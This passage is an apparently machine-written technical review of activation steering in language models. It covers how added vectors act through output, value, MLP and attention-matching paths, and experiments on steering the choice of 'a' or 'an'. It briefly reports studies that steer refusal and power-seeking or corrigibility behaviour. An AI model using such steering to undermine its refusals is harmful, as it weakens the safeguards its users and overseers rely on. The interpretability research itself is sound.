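# How predictable linear activation steering is for lexical, syntactic and long-range language processing

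## Activation steering and what it means for it to be predictable

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or rewording the prompt. While the model runs, an experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal state, and the model continues computing from the altered state. The method takes little compute and often works for broad qualities of text such as topic or sentiment. But producing language also involves much narrower choices, such as whether to write "a" or "an", whether a verb should be singular or plural, and which of two people in a sentence is the one leaving. It is unclear whether steering works equally well on all of these, or whether anyone could predict where it will work.

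### From text to a prediction

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In GPT-2-XL, the model in the first experiments described below, each vector has 1,600 numbers. A stack of layers then refines these vectors one layer at a time. The vector the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Layers add to hidden states and do not overwrite them, as the update rule given by Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, makes plain:

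h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + block_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

Here ℓ is the layer number and "block" is whatever that layer computes. A vector added at layer 10 therefore stays in the running sum at later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Each layer has a small feed-forward network (the multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's hidden state separately, and attention, which moves information between tokens. Attention lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions, a limit that Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) stress in *PatchLens*, a browser tool that lets non-experts look inside a model. So if a verb depends on a noun six words back, attention has to carry the relevant information forward.

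After the last layer, the model rescales the final hidden state and multiplies it by the output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score called its logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. When only two continuations matter, such as "is" and "are", the useful quantity is the difference between their logits, which equals the logarithm of the odds between the two words.

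### Adding a vector

*Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method in its present form. Work in 2022 had found steering vectors by gradient descent, which required a separate optimisation for each vector, and Turner and colleagues showed that subtracting one hidden state from another was enough. They ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through GPT-2-XL, recorded the hidden states at one layer, took the difference, scaled it up and added it to the hidden states while the model processed a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful". When the two prompts were "weddings" and a blank, over 90% of completions mentioned weddings at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering. A later version of the paper, retitled *Steering Language Models With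 Activation Engineering*, extended the method to LLaMA-3 and OPT.

In symbols, steering replaces a hidden state h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is the strength. Turner and colleagues typically used strengths between 3 and 15 in absolute value, and they picked both the strength and the layer by grid search, that is, by trying many combinations and keeping what worked. That is a perfectly sensible way to get a demonstration, but it is the opposite of a forecast.

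A single pair of prompts makes for a noisy direction, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more ways than the intended one. Contrastive Activation Addition, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes as the many-pair generalisation of the same idea, averages the accidents away. The underlying recipe is the difference in means. Take a set X₁ of examples with some property and a contrasting set X₂, and compute

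v = (average h over X₁) − (average h over X₂)

Averaging removes only incidental features that vary from example to example. If the plural sentences in a data set also happen to be longer, v will reflect length as well as grammatical number. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that even where a concept corresponds to a direction, the direction recovered from a finite data set may also reflect other factors that occurred alongside the concept.

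### A fixed push and two kinds of transplant

Much of the evidence people cite about steering comes from experiments that did not add a fixed vector. Two other interventions resemble steering, but both take something from a second input.

Activation patching, the cruder of the two, replaces a whole hidden state (or some other internal value) with the one from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with landmarks. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one value with the saved one, and checks whether the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". If they do, that location in the model carries some information about the difference between the two prompts. The experimenter doesn't need to know what that information is or in which direction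 it lies.

One-direction interchange is more selective. It leaves the hidden state alone except for its coordinate along a single direction a, and gives that coordinate the value it has on the other input. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of such methods on linguistic tasks, use this formula, written here for a direction a of length 1:

h_b* = h_b + (h_s·a − h_b·a) a

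The subscript b marks the base input, which the model is processing, and s marks the source input, which supplies the new coordinate. Steering and interchange both add a multiple of a fixed direction. In steering the multiple is a constant α, whereas in an interchange it is the difference between the two inputs' coordinates, so it changes with each pair. For example, if two singular sentences have coordinates −3 and −1 along a number direction and a typical plural sentence has +2, an interchange with the plural sentence moves both to +2, while adding a constant 4 moves them to +1 and +3. The two operations are equivalent only if all singular sentences share one coordinate and all plural sentences share another.

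The direction a can be a difference in means, or it can be learned through training. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns it through training. In the one-direction version that Arora and colleagues use, the search starts from a random direction, performs the interchange, measures the probability the model now assigns to the source sentence's answer, and adjusts the direction to raise that probability. The model's own weights stay frozen. The same procedure can find a subspace of several dimensions, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates. DAS may be too powerful, since Arora and colleagues confirmed earlier findings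 that it can make a model produce arbitrary pairings of inputs and outputs. A high score may therefore partly reflect the search rather than anything the model normally does. They correct for this by also testing each method on an arbitrary mapping.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden state, with patching, which replaces the hidden state with one from another run. The tasks were turning present-tense verbs into the past in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. Shih and colleagues gave each model a prompt with scrambled examples, which hides the task, and tried to restore the right answer. Patching in the final token's hidden state from a run with correct examples, at one layer, had less than 2% of the effect of patching that layer and all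 later ones. A steering vector scaled to the natural difference between the two runs did about as badly. But steering vectors 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the median natural change recovered 54% and 82% of the full effect. In both settings, a one-layer patch would therefore have been a very poor guide to whether steering could succeed, although Shih and colleagues had selected these settings because steering worked strongly there.

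### Three senses of "predictable"

Adding αv while the model processes input x changes the logit difference between two candidate words by Δ(x, α). One might want Δ to have at least three properties.

One form of predictability is proportionality, where doubling the steering strength α doubles the effect, so that Δ(x, α) = c(x)·α for some slope c(x). It makes sense to require this of logits rather than probabilities, because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. Raising the logit difference between two words from 0 to 2 raises the favoured word's share of their combined probability from 50% to 88%, but a further increase of 2 adds only 10 points.

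Another kind of predictability is uniformity across inputs, meaning that Δ(x, α) is about the same for every x. Proportionality does not guarantee this, because the slope c(x) could be large for one sentence, zero for another and negative for a third. Steering is uneven in this way for many targets, as Braun (2025) discusses in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Although the vector is constant, the hidden state it is added to and the computation that follows vary with the input.

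Another sense of predictability is forecasting, in which the experimenter uses a measurement on the unsteered model to predict Δ before running the intervention. Billa starts from the premise that practitioners have no such measurement and choose layers by trial and error. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) pursues a looser version of this goal. It tries to predict, before the model has generated its full reply, whether a steering attempt will succeed.

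Anyone who wants to use steering needs above all to predict its effect. Proportionality and uniformity are valuable mainly because together they make this easy. If both hold, the slope measured on one sentence applies to every other sentence at every strength. But an effect can be predictable without either property. If it levels off at high strength and varies between sentences, someone could still predict it by knowing the shape of the curve and which property of the sentence sets its height.

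### Three kinds of processing

Each kind of processing has a convenient minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one relevant feature.

An example for word forms is the choice between "a" and "an", as in "a banana" and "an apple". The article depends on the first sound of the next word, not its spelling, which is why *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) also uses "a university" and "an hour". This choice requires only one fact about one word, but the fact concerns a word the model has yet to produce.

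For grammar, Arora and colleagues use subject-verb agreement across a phrase, as in "The author near the senators is" and "The authors near the senators are". The correct verb again depends on a single fact, whether the subject is singular or plural, but the model must take that fact from the right noun. The noun nearest the verb is "senators" in both sentences, and agreeing with it would give the wrong verb in the first.

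Reference is different again, because the answer is an individual rather than a category. In "John told Mary to leave", the person who is to leave is Mary, and in "John promised Mary to leave" it is John. Linguists call this control. The verb "leave" has no stated subject in either sentence, and the choice between "told" and "promised" determines who the understood subject is. The pair comes from *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026). Pronouns pose a similar problem, since a reader has to work out who "she" is. Singular and plural recur in every text, so it is clear which two groups of sentences to average for a difference in means, but a particular John and Mary may appear in only one passage. A vector that contrasts John-answers with Mary-answers might simply favour one name over the other, and it is less clear which two groups to use to change who leaves.

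Lexical, syntactic and long-range processing can differ both in how far apart the related words are and in what kind of computation connects them. Ordering them as short, medium and long range would conflate these two variables.

| Processing | Related words close together | Related words far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of a/an | "an apple" | does not arise: the next word always decides |
| Agreement | "The author is" | "The author near the senators is" |
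| Reference | "Mary hurt herself" | "Mary met the lawyers on Monday, and by the weekend she" |

If steering reliably shifts "a" to "an" but fails on pronouns whose antecedents are a sentence back, the cause could be distance, the type of computation, or both. We can't tell which from that comparison alone. Agreement can span a long phrase, and coreference, where two expressions refer to the same person, can hold between nearby words, so steering long-range agreement and short-range coreference would be much more informative.

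### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual explanation for why adding a vector has a sensible effect is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states, with the distance along a direction giving the strength of the feature. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, that some or many features are directions, from a strong form, that all or the vast majority are. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative.

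The strong form now looks false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some language models represent as points on a circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday then points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector moves every day forward by one. Lee and colleagues also complain that the weak form is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. They want claims of linearity to specify the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the data set. By that standard, finding a direction for grammatical number is not evidence for or against a direction for who is to leave.

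Steering also needs more than the existence of a direction. Braun lists stronger properties that a direction may have. "Universality" means that the same direction works in every context. "Scalability" means that the strength of the feature varies steadily with the distance along the direction, perhaps up to some limit. Universality roughly corresponds to uniformity across inputs, and scalability to a weaker form of proportionality. Neither follows from the weak hypothesis. Braun thinks that partly satisfying these properties is often good enough for steering. That seems fair for sentiment, where a rough shift is enough, but less reassuring for a verb that is either right or wrong.

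Being able to read a feature along a direction also does not guarantee control over it. Lee and colleagues describe Park and others' version of the hypothesis, which separates the claim that a simple linear classifier can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can change it. Park and others proved that the two go together under a suitable way of measuring angles between hidden states, but the proof covers only the last layer, just before the output matrix. Billa notes that researchers usually steer in the middle of the network, where many layers of computation remain between the added vector and the output.

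## The routes by which an added vector reaches the output

A vector added in the middle of a network can change the next word in three ways. It can stay in the residual stream until the output matrix turns it into logits, it can alter the content that later layers compute and copy between tokens, or it can alter which earlier tokens the model copies from. Changing the content tends to have a similar effect in every sentence, while the effect of changing which tokens are copied from depends much more on the rest of the sentence.

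### Straight to the output matrix

If no later layer cancels αv, it reaches the output matrix. Ignoring the final rescaling, it changes the logit difference between "are" and "is" by

α v·(u_are − u_is)

where u_are and u_is are the rows of the output matrix for the two words. Nothing in this expression depends on the prompt, so the effect is proportional to the strength, equal for all sentences and easy to forecast. The rescaling spoils this a little, since it divides by the size of the hidden state, which varies from sentence to sentence.

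Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) isolated this route in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors, one layer at a time, to improve mathematical reasoning. A vector added at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B has no later layer to pass through, yet it closed over half of the gap between the base model and full training. It mostly raised the logit of "To", and starting the unsteered model's answer with "To" gave about three quarters of that gain. Sinii and colleagues added the vector at every position, but it mainly changed the first word of the answer, presumably because "To" was a plausible next word there and rarely was later.

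### Through the value path and the MLPs

Each layer has several parallel attention heads. A head multiplies every token's hidden state by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, which is the content the head can copy. The head compares the query at the current position i with the key at each position j up to and including i, and turns the results into weights w_ij that sum to 1. Its output at position i is the weighted average Σ_j w_ij c_j, where c_j is the value at position j.

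Suppose an experimenter adds αv to the hidden state of every token. The value matrix turns this into the same extra term, αr_c, in every value, and the output becomes

Σ_j w_ij (c_j + αr_c) = Σ_j w_ij c_j + αr_c

The attention weights add up to 1, so the extra term factors out of the sum. The head therefore adds the same term to its output whether it attends to "author", to "senators" or to both. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi et al., 2025) proves this for vectors added directly to the values.

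Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, derived the corresponding term for vectors added to the hidden state. They steered refusal, meaning whether a model declines a request, and looked at which words the term favours. In one head of Gemma 2 2B, these words included "prohibition" and "forbidding", even for a steering vector that itself favoured no recognisable set of words.

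The multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) can't select between tokens either, but they are nonlinear, so their response to αv depends on what the hidden state already contains. Sinii and colleagues added a constant vector in the Qwen model and measured how much the resulting shifts in later layers varied across tokens. One layer after the addition, the cosine similarity between a token's shift and the average shift was at least 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). It then fell but stayed above 0.3, and rose again near the end, so the shifts remained partly aligned across tokens.

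Sinii and colleagues added a vector one layer before the last and tested which parts of the final layer carried its effect. Adding the vector after the attention step, so that only the MLP and the output matrix received it, kept over half of the gain. Adding it to any single head's query or key had little effect, but adding it to the value of one particular head recovered the full gain. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding it after attention kept about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest.

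### Through the matching path

The raw score between positions i and j is s_ij = q_i·k_j/√d, where q_i is the query, k_j is the key and d is their length. Softmax turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Adding αv to every hidden state adds a constant αr_q to every query and a constant αr_k to every key. Multiplying out gives the new score:

s_ij + α(q_i·r_k)/√d + α(r_q·k_j)/√d + α²(r_q·r_k)/√d

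Of the three added terms, only the one containing k_j differs from one earlier token to another. The other two raise all the scores for position i equally, which leaves the softmax weights unchanged because the numerator and the denominator are multiplied by the same factor. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) made this point about the constants that some models add to their keys. For example, scores of 0.1 and 0.2 give the same weights as scores of 5.1 and 5.2. Torop and colleagues conclude that steering the keys of a head has no effect. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, add that the weights stay the same only if r_q·k_j is equal for all the tokens.

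Take a verb whose head must choose between two nouns, with scores of 2 and 1:

| Change | Scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 1 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| A constant added to both keys raises both scores by 0.8 | 2.8 and 1.8 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| A vector added to the query raises them by 0.3 and 1.8 | 2.3 and 2.8 | 0.38 and 0.62 |

The push on the query reverses the preference because it favours the second noun by 1.5, which is more than the original gap of 1. If the scores had started at 6 and 1, the same push would have left 97% of the weight on the first noun. A vector that favours the right token may therefore not change the outcome, depending on how large the other token's lead was.

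The push also depends on each token only through its key. If keys encode grammatical number, for example, a fixed vector can draw attention towards plural nouns in every sentence. It could also favour names, grammatical subjects or the word "Mary". But it can't favour Mary in one passage and John in the next unless the favoured name's key differs from the other's in the same way in both passages.

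An experimenter can avoid this cancellation by adding the vector only at Mary's position. This shifts only the key there, so Mary's score rises or falls relative to John's. But the experimenter has then already chosen which name to single out.

### Why the cancellation is only approximate

Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score then depends on the distance between the two tokens as well as on their content, as the formula in *RoPE attention is an exact forward-pass gradient step with softmax intact* (2026) shows. A constant added to the keys before the rotation no longer shifts every score equally. In the example, it might add 0.8 to the nearer noun's score but only 0.4 to the more distant noun's, which changes the weights from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.80 and 0.20. *LLM Biases* (2026) shows that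 even identical keys can receive different scores at different distances, and that the resulting bias need not favour either recent or early tokens.

Torop and colleagues leave rotary encoding out of their derivation and say that their arguments extend to it with minor modifications. This is right if the constant is added after the rotation, but a vector added to the hidden state is rotated along with everything else. The remaining effect is a preference for certain distances between tokens, which is little help in picking out a particular person.

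Normalisation is the other complication. Before attention, the model divides each hidden state by the root mean square of its entries. Cheng and colleagues show that this scales the added vector differently for each token, giving it a larger effect on tokens with small hidden states. The shift in the keys is then no longer constant, and the shift in the values keeps its direction but varies in size. At very high strengths, αv is much larger than the original hidden states, so the normalised states become similar and the attention head can barely distinguish tokens.

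The cancellation also applies only to the part of the vector that reaches a head unprocessed. Earlier layers respond to the added vector differently at each token, so the hidden states, and with them the queries and keys, change differently from token to token. How much all of this matters in practice has to be tested by experiment.

### What happens when attention cannot change

Cheng and colleagues ran their tests on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They added difference-in-means vectors, which made the models more or less likely to refuse, at every token from a middle layer. For each word generated, they first ran the model without steering and stored its attention weights. They then ran it with steering but forced every head to use the stored weights, so the vector could not affect which tokens the model attended to. In separate tests, they froze the values instead, or removed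 only the vector's direct contribution to the values or to the MLPs.

| Intervention during steering | Average loss of steering success, in percentage points | Range over models and prompt sets |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights frozen | 8.83 | 3 to 15 |
| Values frozen | 64.00 | 47 to 96 |
| Vector's direct contribution to the values removed | 47.00 | 17 to 86 |
| Vector's direct contribution to the MLPs removed | 45.17 | 23 to 76 |

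The losses overlap, so they can't be treated as shares of a total. But the difference between the first two rows is large and held in all three models. Steering had succeeded on 80% to 100% of prompts, so freezing attention removed roughly a tenth of the effect.

A second analysis, in which Cheng and colleagues estimated how much each connection between the models' components contributed to steering, gave a consistent result. Connections into queries make up between 46% and 65% of all connections after the steering layer. But of the most important connections, none led into queries or keys in Gemma, and only about 6% did in Qwen and 7.5% in Llama. At least half of the most important connections led into MLPs.

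These findings all concern a single concept, refusal, and Cheng and colleagues say that some of them may be unique to it. Refusal may also be an unusually favourable case, because it depends on the request as a whole, and once a refusal is likely, the model can continue it without finding one particular earlier word. The experiment also measured whether refusal depended on changes in attention, not whether attention changed. A vector could therefore disturb the matching path considerably without affecting refusal, and the damage would show only on some other task.

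### Steering that does move attention

Torop and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on truthfulness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility by adding difference-in-means vectors directly to the queries, the values or both. In 13 of 16 comparisons, one of these variants worked better than adding a vector in any of seven other places, so query steering can be useful.

When Llama had to choose between a true and a false answer printed in the prompt, query steering reached 84.4% accuracy and value steering 79.0%. When the model had to write its own answer, value steering produced true and informative answers 83.1% of the time, against 65.8% for query steering. Torop and colleagues suggest that shifting attention, as query steering does, helps more when the right answer is already in the text. The pattern was the same in Gemma, though the gap on multiple choice was under one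 percentage point.

Queries could also be steered 3 to 8 times more strongly than values before the output deteriorated. A vector added to a head's shared input pushes its queries and values with the same strength, so the values limit that strength and the queries stay well below their own limit. This may partly explain why ordinary steering, which adds the vector further upstream, works so little through matching.

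Luo and colleagues studied the side effects of query steering. In the texts they examined, which averaged about 250 tokens, 80% of a head's attention went to fewer than 30 tokens, which they call focus tokens. Steering the queries towards power-seeking often drew attention away from these tokens. They lost at least 10% of the attention in 31% of cases, where each case is one head at one step of generation.

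On 100 arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, steering reduced the model's accuracy from 75% to 53%. In 11% of responses, the steered model wrote that necessary information was missing when it was in the prompt. One problem began by stating that a pizza delivery cost $15, but the model answered that it could not work out the total because the cost of the pizza was not given.

To fix this, Luo and colleagues propose steering via key-orthogonal projections. For each head, they collect the differences between the keys of focus tokens and those of other tokens, and find the few directions that account for most of the differences. They delete these directions from the steering vector in the 20% of heads most at risk. On the same 100 questions, accuracy recovered to 70% and false claims of missing information fell to 1%, while the power-seeking score barely changed (2.43 against 2.50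 on a scale from 1 to 4). In a test of finding one item in a 16,000-token text, using a different steering vector, the model scored 97.8% unsteered, 72.6% with ordinary query steering and 88.2% with the corrected version.

This is consistent with the attention-freezing result because the two studies added vectors in different places. A vector added to a head's query can act only by changing that head's attention weights, and when Luo and colleagues tried to suppress all such changes, most of the steering disappeared too. Cheng and colleagues added their vector to the hidden state, from which it could also affect the output by other routes. Rerouting attention is also only one way to harm a model's arithmetic. In the main comparison by Luo and colleagues, adding a vector to the hidden state reduced GSM8K accuracy from 75.2% to 14.0%, while query steering reduced it to 22.5%. They leave open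 how much of the hidden-state loss comes from attention.

When a task consists of following links between items, the balance between the routes can be the reverse of what Cheng and colleagues found. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, studied Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs the same layers several times. They gave it sentences describing who passes a letter to whom and asked who holds it after eight transfers. The lightly fine-tuned model got none of 256 questions right, but got 251 right with a trained adjustment to its hidden states between passes. The unadjusted model got 248 right when Wu and colleagues copied in only the attention weights of 16 heads from the adjusted run, and none when they copied in only the values. In small models trained to walk along graphs, the attention weights accounted for only part of the effect.

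The adjustment was a learned linear map, so the change it made to each hidden state depended on what that state contained, whereas a fixed vector adds the same change to every state. The experiment is good evidence that following links can depend almost entirely on matching, but it doesn't show that adding a fixed vector could control it.

### A prediction for language

Processing that depends on choosing a particular earlier token should therefore be harder to steer with one fixed vector than processing that depends on a recurring category. Subject-verb agreement depends on such a category, grammatical number. In "The author near the senators is", the model needs only the subject's number to choose the verb. A vector added after the attention step can push "is" towards "are" through the value path, the MLPs or the output matrix, whichever noun the model attended to. Agreement should therefore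 be steerable even across a long phrase.

In "John promised Mary to leave", a vector added in a late layer to favour "Mary" would favour that name in every other sentence too. Changing who leaves requires changing which person the model selects, and a constant vector can do little to change that if the model selects the person by matching.

The clearest evidence against this prediction would be a fixed vector that changed who an expression refers to in new passages as reliably as another vector changes singular to plural. The passages would have to vary in names, word order and distance, so that the vector could not succeed just by favouring one kind of token. If it still worked with attention frozen, the model would presumably have turned the relation between person and role into a reusable category earlier, which is one way binding might work. It would also count against the prediction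 if agreement across a long phrase were as hard to steer as reference.

The closest result to a counterexample so far comes from Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*. They gave Llama-3.2-3B a question and 20 passages, one of them labelled as containing the answer, and trained fixed vectors for the queries and keys of the heads that attend most to the relevant passage. Steering 20 heads at the best strength raised accuracy from 59.4% to 67.1%, although the model was not told which passage to use. At about three times that strength, accuracy fell to 45.8%.

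Most of the extra attention came from the attention sink, the opening tokens of a text, which absorb attention that heads don't use elsewhere. A fixed vector can express this shift because it is a preference for one kind of token over another. The vectors also favored the relevant passage over the irrelevant ones. In one head, its share rose from 0.21 to 0.40, while the largest share of any irrelevant passage rose only from 0.16 to 0.21. But these heads already preferred the relevant passage on average, and the vectors strengthened that preference. When Zhu and colleagues instead used the labels to raise the right passage's weights directly, accuracy reached 91.6%. They caution against comparing the two accuracy figures closely, because some of the other passages also contained a reasonable answer.

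## Steering word-level features

If steering works best on categories that recur in every text, the choice between "a" and "an" should be one of the easiest things to steer. Kim and Lee studied this choice in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 3 1B. They looked for a direction that separates words taking "a" from words taking "an", checked whether it was the only one, and tested whether moving activations along it changes the article.

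### Finding the direction

Every token has an embedding, the vector that represents it before the first layer. The embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, so any information it contains about the word's first sound does not depend on the surrounding sentence.

Kim and Lee gave each token a sound label and a spelling label. By sound, a token counted as vowel-initial if, when it came directly after "a" or "an" in Wikipedia, the article was "an" at least 95% of the time. The spelling label depended only on whether the first letter was a, e, i, o or u. They then trained a linear classifier on the roughly 9,000 tokens per model whose two labels agreed, such as "banana" and "apple". The classifier's weights define a single direction in embedding space.

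The test used the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university", whose spelling does not match their sound. A classifier that had learned only spelling would get all of them wrong. The three classifiers made three mistakes in total, including "heir" and "honors" in Qwen.

Kim and Lee tested whether other directions carried the same information by removing each embedding's component along the first direction and training a second classifier on what remained.

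| Model | Exceptions classified correctly | Accuracy of the second classifier | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 of 41 | 40.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 39 of 41 | 38.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 49 of 50 | 51.7% | 56.9% |

Consonant-initial words outnumber vowel-initial ones by about four to one, so the chance level is not 50%. Kim and Lee estimated it by shuffling the labels 200 times and retraining the classifier each time. The second classifier did worse than chance in all three models, and a small neural network, which could have detected nonlinear traces of the feature, also stayed near chance. As far as these tests can detect, the feature is one-dimensional in the embeddings, but they don't show whether this is also true in the hidden states of later layers.

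The sound labels also came from the articles, so the direction may encode something closer to "takes 'an'" than to "begins with a vowel sound".

### Invented words

Linguists use invented words such as "wug" to test whether a speaker knows a rule or has memorised examples. Kim and Lee tested models in the same way with invented tokens. For each model, they drew 500 random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings of real words. They then set each vector's component along the article direction to 30 different values, which gave 30 versions of each token that differed only in that component.

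Kim and Lee put the tokens into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ___", asked the models to translate it into English, and recorded the probabilities of "a" and "an" after "I saw". When the coordinate equalled the average for consonant-initial words, "a" was much more likely than "an" and was the top prediction for almost all the tokens. At the average for vowel-initial words, most tokens received "an", but by a smaller margin. Kim and Lee attribute the asymmetry to "a" being much more common in English.

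This is good evidence that the direction controls the article for words the model has never seen. The effect is also predictable in practice, since the two averages come from the unmodified embeddings and each gives the expected article for most tokens. But the result doesn't establish that the effect is proportional to the size of the shift, because the main curve shows probabilities rather than logits, and averaging over 500 tokens hides how much the slope varies between tokens.

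### Choosing the article before the noun

In the translation test, the invented word was already in the prompt, but in ordinary writing the model chooses the article before the noun appears. With no noun embedding to look up, it must base the choice on some prediction of the next word.

Kim and Lee looked for this forecast with a linear map. The map takes the hidden state from which the model predicts the article and estimates the final hidden state one position later, from which the model predicts the noun. In late layers, the actual next word was among the map's top five predictions up to about 90% of the time, far more often than when they replaced the article with a randomly chosen token. They also constrained the map so that they could run it backwards and carry the article direction back to the point where the model chooses the article.

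They then steered along the direction they had carried back. For each layer, they computed the average coordinate for examples with "a" and for examples with "an". In 1,000 examples of each, they set the coordinate to the other article's average. At the best layers, this switched the model's top choice in about 84% to 90% of cases.

Like an interchange, this moves each hidden state by a different amount, so it is not quite activation steering. Adding the difference between the two averages to every hidden state might flip fewer articles, though scaling that difference up might flip more. Kim and Lee also kept only examples in which the model's top predictions matched both the real article and the real next word, so the rates don't cover cases where the model predicted either one wrongly.

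It is also unclear how much of the steering effect depends on the model's forecast of the noun. By the late layers, the hidden state largely determines which article comes next, and the article indicates how the noun will begin, so the map could partly reflect the choice of article. In that case, the steering direction would partly raise the logit of "an" directly through the output matrix, whatever noun the model has forecast. When Kim and Lee repeated the experiment in Llama 3.3 70B, the forecast appeared at earlier layers than the steering effect, which was confined to the last few. This timing is consistent with a direct effect on the logit, but it would also arise if the model only used its forecast in the late layers.

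In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested the forecast more directly. They gave Qwen 3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which is naturally continued by "an accountant". They then used transcoders, auxiliary networks that reproduce the output of each MLP as a sum of a few learned features. Some of the features active just before the article represented the coming word, "accountant". Switching these features off made the models less likely to choose "an" on prompts they had got right, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely on prompts they had got wrong. Neither intervention had much effect when the correct article was "a", which the models favour anyway.

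Hanna and Ameisen then repeated the interventions with all the other features frozen, so that the "accountant" features could affect the output only directly. The effects were much weaker, and multiplying the features now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore ran through intermediate features that promote "a" or "an". At least in these models, the forecast of the noun helps determine the article.

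However, steering a model towards a later word does not reliably produce the article that goes with it. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the same features in fragments of simple stories, the models often produced the intended word but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This isn't always a mistake, since the word could follow "the" or "her" instead.

Model size also matters. On these prompts, the two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always predicted "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Kim and Lee found a usable forecast in models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, but they had filtered out the examples on which those models failed.

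### Why this is a favourable case

At least one in ten attempts to flip the grammatical article failed, even though it is about as easy a target as steering is likely to get. Its feature occupies one dimension of the embeddings, so there is little doubt about which direction to push in. It has only two options, so pushing away from one means pushing towards the other, whereas an attribute such as a city's country has many possible values. The intervention also acts in the last few layers, where little computation remains that could weaken or redirect it.

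The result does extend beyond English. Kim and Lee repeated the invented-word test on four other alternations, each in a different model:

- The Korean object particle depends on whether the noun ends in a consonant.
- The Turkish ending meaning "in" or "at" depends on the preceding vowel.
- Italian uses "un" or "uno" according to how the next word begins.
- French shortens "le" and "la" to "l'" before a vowel.

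In all four languages, moving along the learned direction clearly shifted the model's top choice to the matching form, although each model favoured one form before steering. In Korean and Turkish, the word that determines the form comes before it, so the model doesn't have to predict that word. In French and Italian, as in English, the word comes after the form, and Kim and Lee could also steer the choice before the word appeared.

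| Model | Switched from the first form to the second | Switched back | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Llama 3.3 70B ("a", "an") | 79.7% | 92.5% | 86.1% |
| French, Lucie 7B ("le" or "la", "l'") | 71.1% | 78.7% | 74.9% |
| Italian, Minerva 7B ("un", "uno") | 67.2% | 65.4% | 66.3% |

The lower rates in French and Italian don't seem to come from worse forecasts. The linear map had the right next word in its top five 94.8% of the time in French and 91.4% in Italian, compared with 81.8% in the 70B English model.

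Kim and Lee also asked the three small models explicitly whether an invented noun begins with a consonant sound, and separately whether it begins with a vowel sound. Varying the coordinate along the English direction had only weak and inconsistent effects on the answers. They suggest that a model can learn which article goes with a word by seeing the two together in the training text, but has to learn facts about pronunciation from passages that describe it. The weak effects are unsurprising if the direction represents "takes 'an'". A vector that controls one use of a feature may therefore do nothing for another, even when a human speaker would use the same knowledge for both.

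### Word meaning

Interventions on meaning have given less decisive results. In *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, Cruz and Aji (2026) added a trained component to SmolLM2-360M, a small frozen model. The component gives each word several vectors for different aspects of its meaning. For "article", one vector is close to "published" and another to "news" and "newspaper". Cruz and Aji asked the model for a substitute for a word in context, increased the contribution of one of the word's vectors by 20%, and checked whether the substitutes that human annotators had proposed became more probable.

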